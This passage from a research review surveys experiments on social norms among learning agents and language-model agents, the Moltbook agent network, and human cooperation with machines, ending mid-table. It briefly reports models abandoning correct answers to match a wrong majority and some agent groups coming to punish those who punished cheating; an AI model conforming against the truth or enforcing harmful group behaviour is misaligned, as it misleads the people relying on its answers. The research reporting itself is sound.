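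The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a rule. When they had one, they first stopped hitting agents that had done nothing wrong, then became better at hitting rule-breakers, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. Agents that also had a pointless rule avoided the poison more successfully throughout, and they ended up eating fewer forbidden berries in total even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

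A pointless rule helps agents learn to enforce a useful one by giving them more practice. Agents new to the game break rules more often when there are two than when there is one, so the others have more chances to learn how to spot a rule-breaker and aim the beam. They can then use the same skill to enforce the useful rule. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives this explanation. Pointless rules may also provide information. The paper cites a 2019 simulation in which groups with pointless rules that imposed little burden held together better when members began to doubt that the group enforced its important rules, because members had more opportunities to see enforcement.

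The pointless rule increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing it later lost the group as much reward as it gained. The rule tended to help more when there were more agents or when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. The experiment also left out second-order free riding, since agents earned points by punishing rule-breakers, and an agent that ate the poison harmed only itself.

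### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn which berries were forbidden from one another's behaviour, whereas Köster and colleagues had decided this in advance. Each agent had access to a record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. It used this record to train a program, called a classifier, to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then received an internal reward for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it didn't.

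In one game, agents could replant a field with red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by agreeing on one. Half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and half got twice as much from green. All preferred eating to planting. Agents with classifiers were better than ordinary learning agents at settling on one colour, and their group earned more even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. Agents with classifiers punished about as often as ordinary agents, but more consistently targeted free riders and those who planted other colours.

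Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. This happened when some agents chanced to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, so that the classifiers learned to label planting blue as acceptable. Planting all red or all green would have been better for half of the agents and no worse for the rest, but further punishment kept the group planting blue, much as one would expect from Boyd and Richerson's result.

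The agents may also lose a norm once everyone follows it. The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they kept training them in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that when nobody breaks a rule, a classifier gets no new examples of punishment and becomes worse at recognizing violations. Another is that agents sometimes punished cooperators by accident, and the classifiers learned from these mistakes. A harmless extra rule might help with the first problem by supplying more violations to learn from.

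Later designs rely less on trial and error than these early ones. In 2024, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents inferred rules from a list of candidates, and Sarkar and colleagues used a language model to predict what a community would criticise. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a built-in motive to punish, so their experiments, like Köster and colleagues', do not explain why a selfish agent would punish others when doing so reduces its own reward.

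### Why many rules allow no excuses

People who enforce a norm have to decide which excuses to accept. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) imagine two roommates, Alice and Bob, who each clean when they think it is their turn. If Alice claims to be too busy, Bob can't check, which tempts her to exaggerate. If they agree that Alice cleans every Sunday, any failure is obvious, but she may have to clean when she is ill.

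In the mathematical model, people first decide whether to contribute to a public good. In the numerical example, contributing normally takes 0.5 from the contributor and gives the others 0.75 in total. It takes 2 from each of the 20% of people in hardship, so the group would be better off if they didn't contribute. Observers see who contributed, but sometimes mistake an ordinary free rider for someone in hardship. They then decide whom to trust. Trusting someone means giving up 1 and getting back 2 if that person repays, so it is worthwhile only if at least half of those they trust repay. Patient people contribute and repay because they want others to trust them later, while impatient people care less about this.

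Under a flexible norm, observers trust contributors and anyone who appears to have been in hardship. Suppose observers believe 40% of false excuses, 60% of people are patient enough to repay trust, and 30% would free ride in normal circumstances if a false excuse might work. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are in hardship, of whom 120 would repay. Of the other 800, 240 free ride, and observers believe the false excuses of 96. Only 120 of the 296 people with an accepted excuse, or 41%, would repay. Observers do better not to trust people with excuses, so the flexible norm collapses.

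Under a rigid norm, observers trust only contributors. More people then contribute, because an excuse no longer protects their reputation. Suppose 85% contribute in normal circumstances and 40% do even in hardship. Of the 760 contributors, 560 would repay, or 74%, so it makes sense to trust them. But the 80 contributors in hardship each give up 2 to provide the others with only 0.75. When people are patient and false excuses rarely work, a flexible norm can survive and avoids this waste.

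The sanction in this model is a loss of trust, which costs observers nothing to impose. Refusing to trust someone who probably won't repay even saves them money, so second-order free riding does not arise. But observers need a common standard for judging others, and Lie-Panis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how people agree on one.

They predict stricter rules among strangers than among friends, and less allowance for excuses that are hard to verify. For example, people often give up their seats to women in late pregnancy but rarely to women in early pregnancy, whose needs are similar but less visible. They collected no new data, and some of the patterns they cite have other explanations. Societies that face disease, scarcity or conflict tend to have stricter norms, but this could be because they need closer coordination to survive, rather than because their members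 trust one another less. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the need for coordination constant and varying only how easily observers can check an excuse.

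## Whether norms form among language-model agents

In most of the machine experiments described so far, the researchers built in a reason to comply or to punish. Language-model agents have no such built-in reason, but they were trained on text full of human norms. Researchers have therefore put groups of these agents together to see whether they develop shared expectations.

### Agreeing on a letter

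In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, a coordination game that researchers also use with people. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random. Each chose one letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five interactions. Its instructions described a game between two players and didn't mention a wider group.

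All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The four models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, all from 2023 and 2024. With every model, each group came to use a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

In a version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated its letter after its first interaction if it had matched and switched if it hadn't. These reactions alone can't produce agreement. If an agent using Q meets one using M and both switch, the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement depends on a longer memory. An agent that has seen a letter succeed is less likely to drop it after one failure, so a letter that is already common gains users.

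Memory also led agents to favour one letter, M. Agents with no memory chose Q and M about equally often. But an agent that had matched on M and then failed with it chose M again 15.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for Q after the same history. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and most groups went on to settle on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a group preference that does not appear when agents are tested individually.

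The shared letter is a convention rather than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The researchers tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the language-model agents, the necessary share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

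Group size also affects which word a group settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each of four models was to choose a word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run with the models themselves. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group. Their effect averages out in a large one, so every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The size at which this began ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

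Testing one agent is a poor way to predict what a group will do. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups based on two of the models favoured "her" and those based on the other two favoured "his".

### Giving to strangers

No agent in the naming game gains by letting a partner down. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game, in which cooperating means giving up resources. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round the program pairs them, and one agent in each pair can give units to the other, which receives twice as many. The roles alternate, and no two agents meet twice, so no agent can repay a favour directly.

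If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, the group's total doubles in each round after the first, and the agents end with an average of 30,720 units. But each donor is better off keeping its units unless later donors treat it differently because of what it gave. Donors therefore see how the recipient has recently behaved.

In theory, agents that give only to those who have given before can hold off free riders if the chance of knowing a recipient's record, multiplied by the benefit of a gift, exceeds the gift's cost. Gifts double in value here, so that chance must be above one half. But second-order free riders, who give to everybody, earn as much as agents that refuse free riders, and can spread until free riding is profitable again. More stable norms don't count a refusal against a donor if the recipient had a bad record. Donors can apply such a norm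 only if they know how the recipient behaved and toward whom.

Before playing, each agent writes itself a strategy. After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents write strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those based on GPT-4o. Groups using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little improvement. All three models date from 2024. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate rules for whom to refuse, some of which took account of how the recipient's own partners had behaved. Anagnou and Salge note that when agents could also pay to punish, the Claude agents did so sparingly and earned somewhat more, while the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

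Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies that the first agents happened to write, as one would expect if several norms are possible. But the increase in giving may not come from the survival of successful strategies. Claude may instead tend to write a more generous strategy each time it reads an old one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that a control for this was missing and adds one to a different game by including a condition in which success has no effect on which strategies survive.

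Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami tested Axelrod's metanorms with agents that could discuss the situation in words (*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, 2024). The agents came to punish those who failed to punish cheating. According to Anagnou and Salge, the outcome was different in two of ten runs in which the instructions made agents very bold and very vengeful. In those two runs, nearly all the agents cheated and punished anyone who punished cheating, apparently because they saw such punishment as disturbing the peace. This fits Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the study used a model from 2024 or earlier.

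### Hundreds of agents without sanctions

The donor game involves a dozen agents that can see one another's records. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) studied much larger groups without those records. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all smaller versions of their makers' models. Each model wrote a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a computer program, which played 20 rounds without consulting the model again. Half of the strategies came from instructions to favour the group, using words such as "prosocial", and half from instructions to favour oneself. The researchers collected 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a game in which enough players must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that can run out.

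Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could neither identify a free rider nor object to one. The group-minded strategies were often conditional. In the four-player public goods game, those from Claude and GPT roughly followed the rule of cooperating if at least one other player had cooperated in the last round, while Gemini's were closer to requiring that all three had.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, and who tend to copy other users who earn more. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

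| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Group earnings, groups of 4 | Group earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Earnings are on a scale from the worst possible total for the group (0%) to the best (100%).

The researchers' explanation is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will contain only such users, but practically no group of 64 will. In the public goods game, group size also changed the payoffs. The multiplier was always two, so a contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, which made free riding more tempting in larger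 groups.

People don't necessarily respond the same way. Participants in Pereda and colleagues' experiments gave about as much in groups of 1,000 as in groups of 100, but unlike the programs, they were not copying the highest earner over hundreds of generations. The programs had no way to sanction one another, so the simulation shows how cooperation fares without enforcement, but not whether language-model agents would develop enforcement if they had the means.

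### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents can post. Their human owners can only watch. No experimenter gave the agents a game to play, so the site might reveal norms that they develop on their own.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of 148,000 agents during the site's first month and looked for norms in the 189 communities with enough posts to analyse. A program grouped each community's posts by meaning, and a language model read ten typical posts from each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. The model found at least one norm in 130 communities (68.8%).

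Posts can be alike for reasons other than norms, such as a community's name suggesting what to write about. Some of the apparent norms were nearly identical messages, written in computer code, for creating and trading a digital token. These messages made up 57% of all posts on the site, and 96% on one day in February.

The flood does test whether agents object to unwelcome behaviour. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the messages in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of those posts were complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of code. Some complaints came from communities that the messages had never reached. Another study of the site, by Manik and Wang, found that posts urging others to do something were more likely to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour.

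Complaints like these are what an observer would see if the agents held a normative expectation. But there was only about one complaint post for every 2,000 token messages, and counting complaints doesn't show whether they changed anyone's behavior.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether individual agents adapt to the agents around them. They found that the average content of the site's posts soon stopped changing, while individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents barely responded to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders emerged.

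Feng and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes. They compared each agent's posts before and after its most popular one, and found that 71% of agents moved further from the interests stated in their profiles. But they also found that agents' activity drifts away from their profiles over their first week, so later posts would show some movement even if upvotes had no effect. A better test would compare popular agents with similar agents whose posts nobody upvoted.

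In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found little resembling conversation among language-model agents. Over 40 days, 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions under their own posts. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on sites used by people. Agents could downvote comments, but did so on only 1,084 of 6.7 million.

Their explanation is that about every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared behaviour before and after. Strict limits, such as on how often agents could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. A pattern that all agents take from the same file would persist even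 if they ignored one another, like the animals' use of a shared waterhole in Anagnou and Salge's example.

The three studies can all be right about what they measured, because posts in a community can share a format and some agents can complain about intruders while hardly any agent changes its behaviour as a result. A researcher who counts similar posts and complaints will report norms, while one who looks for replies or for changes in individual agents will report very little social life. Whether a group maintains a norm depends on whether agents behave differently after others object.

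Even clear evidence of that link would not show whether the agents or their owners were responsible. Owners can steer their agents, and a study by Ning Li traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to people.

### Goals that come from the experimenter

In laboratory games, researchers know what the agents were told, but it is still hard to tell whether cooperation reflects a norm. Agents may cooperate because the instructions give them a reason to, or because they are imitating human text about such games.

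The second criticism of the naming game is that the agents might be reproducing published research. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make it in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

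Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. Every model they questioned assumed that it had a single opponent. For two players, the best strategy is to repeat the first match. In a group, different pairs would settle on different letters, so agents that all followed this strategy rigidly would never agree. The models also can't have learned which letter to prefer from published research, and the preferred letter differed between models.

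The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were reciting a known result. They may still have learned from human text to go along with whatever has worked recently, but the convention would be just as real. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach an equilibrium in coordination games, and a convention among those students would still count as one.

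Anagnou and Salge raise a different objection, about the goal the agents are given. They accept that the naming game passes their three tests for a norm, at least in small groups. But the instructions say that matching earns points and that each player should maximise its points, and theorists have long known that such payoffs produce conventions. The experiment therefore shows that language-model agents can maintain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not what goals they would pursue otherwise.

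Language-model agents at work seldom have a score to maximize. Anagnou and Salge imagine a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but whose training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Nobody can use a payoff table to predict what norms a thousand such agents would form.

The objection is weaker for the donor game. Its instructions tell each agent to maximise its own units and that only the better-performing half will survive, which if anything favours keeping everything. The same instructions led to more giving with one model and less with another, so they can't be the whole explanation. The rest presumably comes from each model's training, which may have taught it to imitate human generosity. A later section describes reasoning models that free ride in a public goods game where some older models cooperate.

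Some evidence suggests that models already have something like social motives when they enter a group. Anagnou and Salge discuss a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which a model read the same wrong answer from several other participants before giving its own. The model often abandoned a correct answer it had given when asked alone. The task offered no points for agreeing, so the tendency probably came from training.

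A model might follow the majority only because the majority is usually right, so Bito and colleagues (2026) had models in a simulated meeting vote on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models showed signs of conforming for social reasons, such as going along with the others more when the vote was public or would count in a performance review. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake, meaning that the model acts as if approval mattered to it because it has learned from people who care about approval.

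The other participants in these tests were only lines of text, but in a real group, a pull towards the majority might help to maintain a norm. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's choice between two opinions depends on how many others hold each one, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. A large group could therefore keep an opinion that its members would not choose alone.

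### Showing that the group maintains the norm

To find out whether agents keep up a norm of their own, an experiment would have to leave the goal to them and let them affect one another. Suppose four language-model agents play the running example, and each learns how the pot works but receives no instruction to earn tokens. Suppose also that they can comment on one another's contributions, and that after some rounds all four contribute 100 tokens. The researchers would then need several comparisons:

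1. **Without reactions.** The agents still see what everyone contributes but can't comment. If contributions stay at 100 in groups that never had comments, the model's own habits are enough to explain them. If contributions fall when comments stop, the comments were sustaining them.
2. **With misplaced reactions.** Each agent receives comments that agents in another group wrote about somebody else. If these work just as well, the agents are responding to the presence of criticism and not to what it is about.
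3. **Many runs.** If every group settles on 100 tokens, the level may be built into the model.
4. **With a stated goal.** Other groups receive an instruction to maximise their tokens. The difference shows how much of the behaviour depends on the experimenter's goal.
5. **Before and after fine-tuning.** Developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it to be helpful. Running both versions would show which stage the tendency to cooperate comes from. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced conformity, sharply in some models and only slightly in others.

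The game should also look unfamiliar, to limit what agents can copy from published experiments. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known game is enough. They would prefer an entirely new one, but then researchers would have no human results to compare with the agents' results.

If a norm outlasts the comments, the agents may have internalised it, as people do, or they may be repeating what is in their memory. Researchers could replace the agents one at a time with newcomers that have no memory of the game. If the newcomers contribute 100 tokens only in groups where others still react to low contributions, the group is passing the norm on.

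Anagnou and Salge suggest running similar tests on systems already in use, by restoring a saved state from the logs and replaying it with some interactions removed. On Moltbook, researchers could replay a community without the complaints about token messages. If the agents then posted no more of these messages than they had originally, the complaints had not been restraining them.

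## Cooperation in groups that mix people and machines

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, even when both behave the same way. Researchers call this the machine penalty. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review the evidence and conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. They distinguish responding to a partner's behaviour from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. For example, a player may correctly expect a machine to contribute but still not believe that anyone would mind if they exploited it.

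### One machine among three people

Mutzner and colleagues tested whether the penalty appears when a machine joins a group of people. They used the game from the running example, with three people and a simple program as the four players. They told 122 of their 236 participants that the fourth player was an AI, and the other 114 that it was human. Under each label, the program followed one of three strategies: contribute everything, match the group's average from the previous round, or contribute nothing. After each of ten rounds, players saw only the group's total.

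Contributions started at roughly 40–50 tokens and fell to 30–40 under both labels, although the researchers had predicted that people would give less alongside an AI. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and a difference of more than about four tokens is unlikely given the data. Under both labels, people gave more if the others had given more in the previous round.

After the ten rounds, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed to be a member of their group, and the label made no detectable difference there either. Expectations, measured after both games, were also similar. The median participant accurately estimated that the others had given about 41 tokens in the group game and thought the group expected about 46. Mutzner and colleagues call this pattern "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that the same norms seemed to guide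 people whether or not the group included a supposed AI, at least under the conditions tested.

Those conditions were narrow. The program couldn't talk or adapt, nobody could punish or reward anyone, and players couldn't tell who had given what. The program's strategy also made little difference to how people played, although each player received 37.5 tokens more per round when the program gave everything than when it gave nothing. If people hardly reacted to the program's behavior, it is less surprising that they ignored its label.

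The four-token limit is also best treated as approximate. The statistical model treats participants as independent, but three of them shared each group and reacted to the same totals, so the margin of error is probably wider than the model estimates. In addition, 44 participants doubted what they had heard about their group. Excluding them still gave no significant difference, but the estimate was less precise.

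### Helping a machine earns less trust

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people. In the main game, a Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary who has none. If the Helper refuses, a Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. A fourth person, the Trustor, sees what either the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenter triples this amount, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

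When the Helper and Punisher were both people, the results depended on who the Beneficiary was:

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust a Helper gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Extra trust a Punisher gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Trust here is the percentage of their money that Trustors sent. People who shared with a bot received about as much trust as people who shared with a human. The gain in trust from sharing rather than refusing was smaller with a bot, because Trustors were more lenient towards people who had refused a bot than towards people who had refused a human.

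People punished a bot Helper's refusals almost as often as a human Helper's (42% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). They therefore held bots to the norm of sharing, but were less willing to enforce it for a bot's benefit.

Makovi and colleagues suggest that people shared money with bots, which have no use for it, to show other people that they are trustworthy. If so, a person's behaviour towards a bot depends partly on what they think human observers expect. In a third study, participants guessed how many others believed that Helpers should share. Those who guessed higher said they would favour sharers over refusers by a wider margin.

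The researchers then told Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. In one study, this message increased the trust bots gained by sharing with humans from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect for humans who shared with bots. In the next, it increased the gain for humans who shared with bots from 37 to 46 points, but had no clear effect for bots. The evidence that the message changes behaviour is weaker than these increases suggest, because the second study's analysis dropped the 22% of people who saw the message but didn't believe it, and they may have been less trusting to begin with.

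### When every partner is a machine

The game of Helpers and Punishers differs from a public goods game in many ways, so it can't show why Mutzner and colleagues found no penalty. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but in some groups the researchers told each player that the other three were machines. Any difference between groups therefore came from what players believed about their partners.

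The table shows how much less people gave when they believed all their partners were machines. The figures are 95% confidence intervals in that game's tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with the four-token limit above.

| What players could see and do | Reduction in contributions |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward one another | 2.2 to 5.9 |
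| Also punish one another | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward and punish one another | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Only the combination of rewards and punishments removed the penalty. When players could only reward, those who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if checking whether they could earn the same rewards while giving less. They stopped when their partners could also punish them. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test. The penalty may also have disappeared partly because supposed humans gave each other about one token less when both rewards and punishments were available than when only one was, though this drop could be due to chance.

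Whether a penalty appears seems to depend more on the number of machines in the group than on whether players see only totals. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that seeing only totals prevented a penalty by hiding the AI's behaviour, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a penalty appeared in the 2025 experiment even when players saw only totals. Makovi and colleagues also ran some groups in which players believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, and these groups gave as much as groups that believed everyone was human. Both experiments therefore found no penalty when at least one other person was in the group.

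Bicchieri's formula, which uses the largest loss that breaking a norm causes any other player, offers one possible reason. Suppose a player in the running example counts only losses to people. If the player withholds 100 tokens, each partner loses 37.5, so the largest loss that counts is 37.5 whether one, two or three partners are human, and zero if all three are machines. A player who instead added up their human partners' losses would mind withholding less each time a machine replaced a person. The results fit the first pattern better, but the mixed groups were exploratory, and the formula doesn't explain everything. People still contribute when they think all their partners are machines, so most of them can't be ignoring a machine's losses entirely.

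Neither experiment tested a mixed group in which players could see what the machine contributed. People might respond differently to an AI that visibly gave nothing than to a person who did the same.

### Partners that can talk

Language models can discuss a game with their partners, and this may weaken the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. People who couldn't chat with the model cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round had almost no further effect. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

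People who could talk thus showed no machine penalty. The experiment doesn't show that talking removed a penalty, because it never had two people play without chatting.

Even when people cooperate with humans and machines at similar rates, their attitudes toward the two may differ. Tit for tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, best describing 40% of participants. With the model, nobody seemed to use it, and 40% appeared to cooperate unconditionally. Anwar and Georgalos caution that these strategies are hard to tell apart when partners rarely defect, because both then lead to constant cooperation.

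People don't always treat generous machines well. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people each played ten prisoner's dilemmas, exchanging messages with a new partner before each one. They knew whether their partners were people or machines. They cooperated significantly less with a language-model agent that always cooperated than with other people, and even less with a selfish agent. Only a "fair" agent, which balanced its own payoff against the joint one and occasionally broke its promises, received as much cooperation as a human partner.

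An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, particularly if the player will never meet it again. GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually met the same player for several more rounds and retaliated when the player defected. Participants' estimates of how often others cooperated predicted their own cooperation better than any other variable Wang and colleagues measured. Those paired with the fair agent gave the highest estimates, while those paired with the agent that always cooperated were split between expecting others to reciprocate and expecting them to exploit it. However, participants gave these estimates after playing, so some may have assumed that others had behaved as they did.

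### How driving assistance changed reciprocity between people

A machine can also affect how people treat one another without being a player itself. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people steered small robotic cars over the internet. The two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and each driver earned more by reaching the far end sooner. A driver who left the road to make way slowed by 75%, but if neither did, the cars crashed. Over ten rounds, the drivers could share the delay by taking turns to give way.

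Some cars braked automatically once when they came close to an obstacle, which gave drivers more time but left the decision to them. Others steered off the road automatically at the last moment. In half of the main experiment, drivers could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
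|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering removed the reason to give way, because a driver who kept going straight no longer risked a head-on crash. At worst, the car swerved by itself. Drivers with automatic steering drove faster and left most of the swerving to the car. They also communicated less, sending a message on 15% of occasions, compared with 42% for drivers without assistance.

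When messages were available, the assisted drivers earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for unassisted drivers. They earned more than even the unassisted pairs who took turns. The steering system mostly solved the problem that reciprocity had helped people deal with.

More worryingly, pairs rarely took turns when cars had both systems, although doing so would have earned them the most. When the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds, drivers also did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five, even though they could now crash. Shirado and colleagues conclude that rebuilding reciprocity may take time and effort. But only 15 pairs experienced the switch, so the experiment could have missed a modest recovery, and five rounds are too few to show how long the effect lasts.

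### When a language model decides for someone

A person can also hand a decision entirely to a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what is appropriate for a language model to do on someone's behalf. They used Krupka and Weber's method, which pays participants for matching the most common rating.

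In the British experiment, participants rated the appropriateness of all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game. Some rated a person's decision, and others rated the same decision by a model to which a person had delegated it. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But when a model made the choice, participants gave lower ratings to the eight splits that left the recipient with £7 or less. The differences were modest, about 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

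Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that people dislike stingy offers more when they come from a model than when they come from a person. But when a model made the offer, an equal split lost about as much approval as a split that gave the recipient £4. People may therefore object partly to letting a model decide at all, even if it decides fairly.

The American experiment used the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Participants considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so, so they didn't seem to object to a machine enforcing fairness. They also didn't think a low offer from a model deserved rejection more than the same offer from a person. But when an offer gave away six or more of the ten units, they found it more acceptable to reject if it came from a model, perhaps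 because the model was giving away too much of someone else's money.

These ratings don't necessarily predict what people do. An earlier study by Borthakur and colleagues found that people were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI than from a person, although that study used a repeated game. The ratings also come from only two Western countries and don't cover public goods games. Mutzner and colleagues asked participants to rate contributions to a public good, and people in both conditions rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. But the question didn't specify whether the contributor was a person or an AI, so we can't tell from the answers how much people think a machine member ought to give.

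## Recognising which game one is in

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenters told the players the rules. Members of a real group usually have to work out for themselves who else is involved, what each person can do, and what everyone gains or loses from each combination of choices. They also have to allow for others seeing the situation differently, and they may notice that some of the rules could be different.

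Suppose one player in the running example misreads the multiplier as 5 instead of 1.5. This player thinks each token contributed returns 1.25 tokens to its contributor, and so contributes everything to earn more. The other three see 100 tokens and may take them as goodwill. When the player discovers the mistake and stops, the others may think a norm has broken down, although none existed.

Players can also face different games even when they agree about the tokens, because some mind breaking a norm more than others do. In Bicchieri's formula, k represents how much a player minds this, and the other players can't see it.

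Some features of a game are harder to change than others. The multiplier might depend on how much a drained meadow yields, but the equal split of the pot is a human choice. If the group divided the pot in proportion to contributions, each token would return 1.5 tokens to its giver, and even a selfish player would contribute everything. That works only if the group can withhold the benefit from people who haven't contributed, which is impossible with clean air. A player who recognises that the equal split is a choice can propose another rule, rather than only trying to persuade the others to contribute.

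### A dilemma that a commitment removes

*Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt, 2021) simulates a story by the economist Daniel Klein in which a government's help creates a social dilemma. Two citizens each choose between the plateau and the flood-prone river plain described earlier, where water is easier to get. The government wants to maximise their total welfare. Klein assumes that extra money matters more to people who have less of it, so after a flood the government can raise the total by taxing a citizen on the plateau to compensate one on the plain.

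Both citizens know this, and each prefers the plain, where the other would pay for any damage. But if both live there, nobody is left to tax, and each gets a welfare of 333. If both had chosen the plateau, each would have got 365.

The government can prevent this by giving up its power to compensate anyone. The table shows one citizen's welfare in both cases. The entries without exact figures follow from the game being a prisoner's dilemma, and those in the last two rows follow because neither citizen affects the other without taxes or compensation.

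| | Other citizen on the plateau | Other citizen on the plain |
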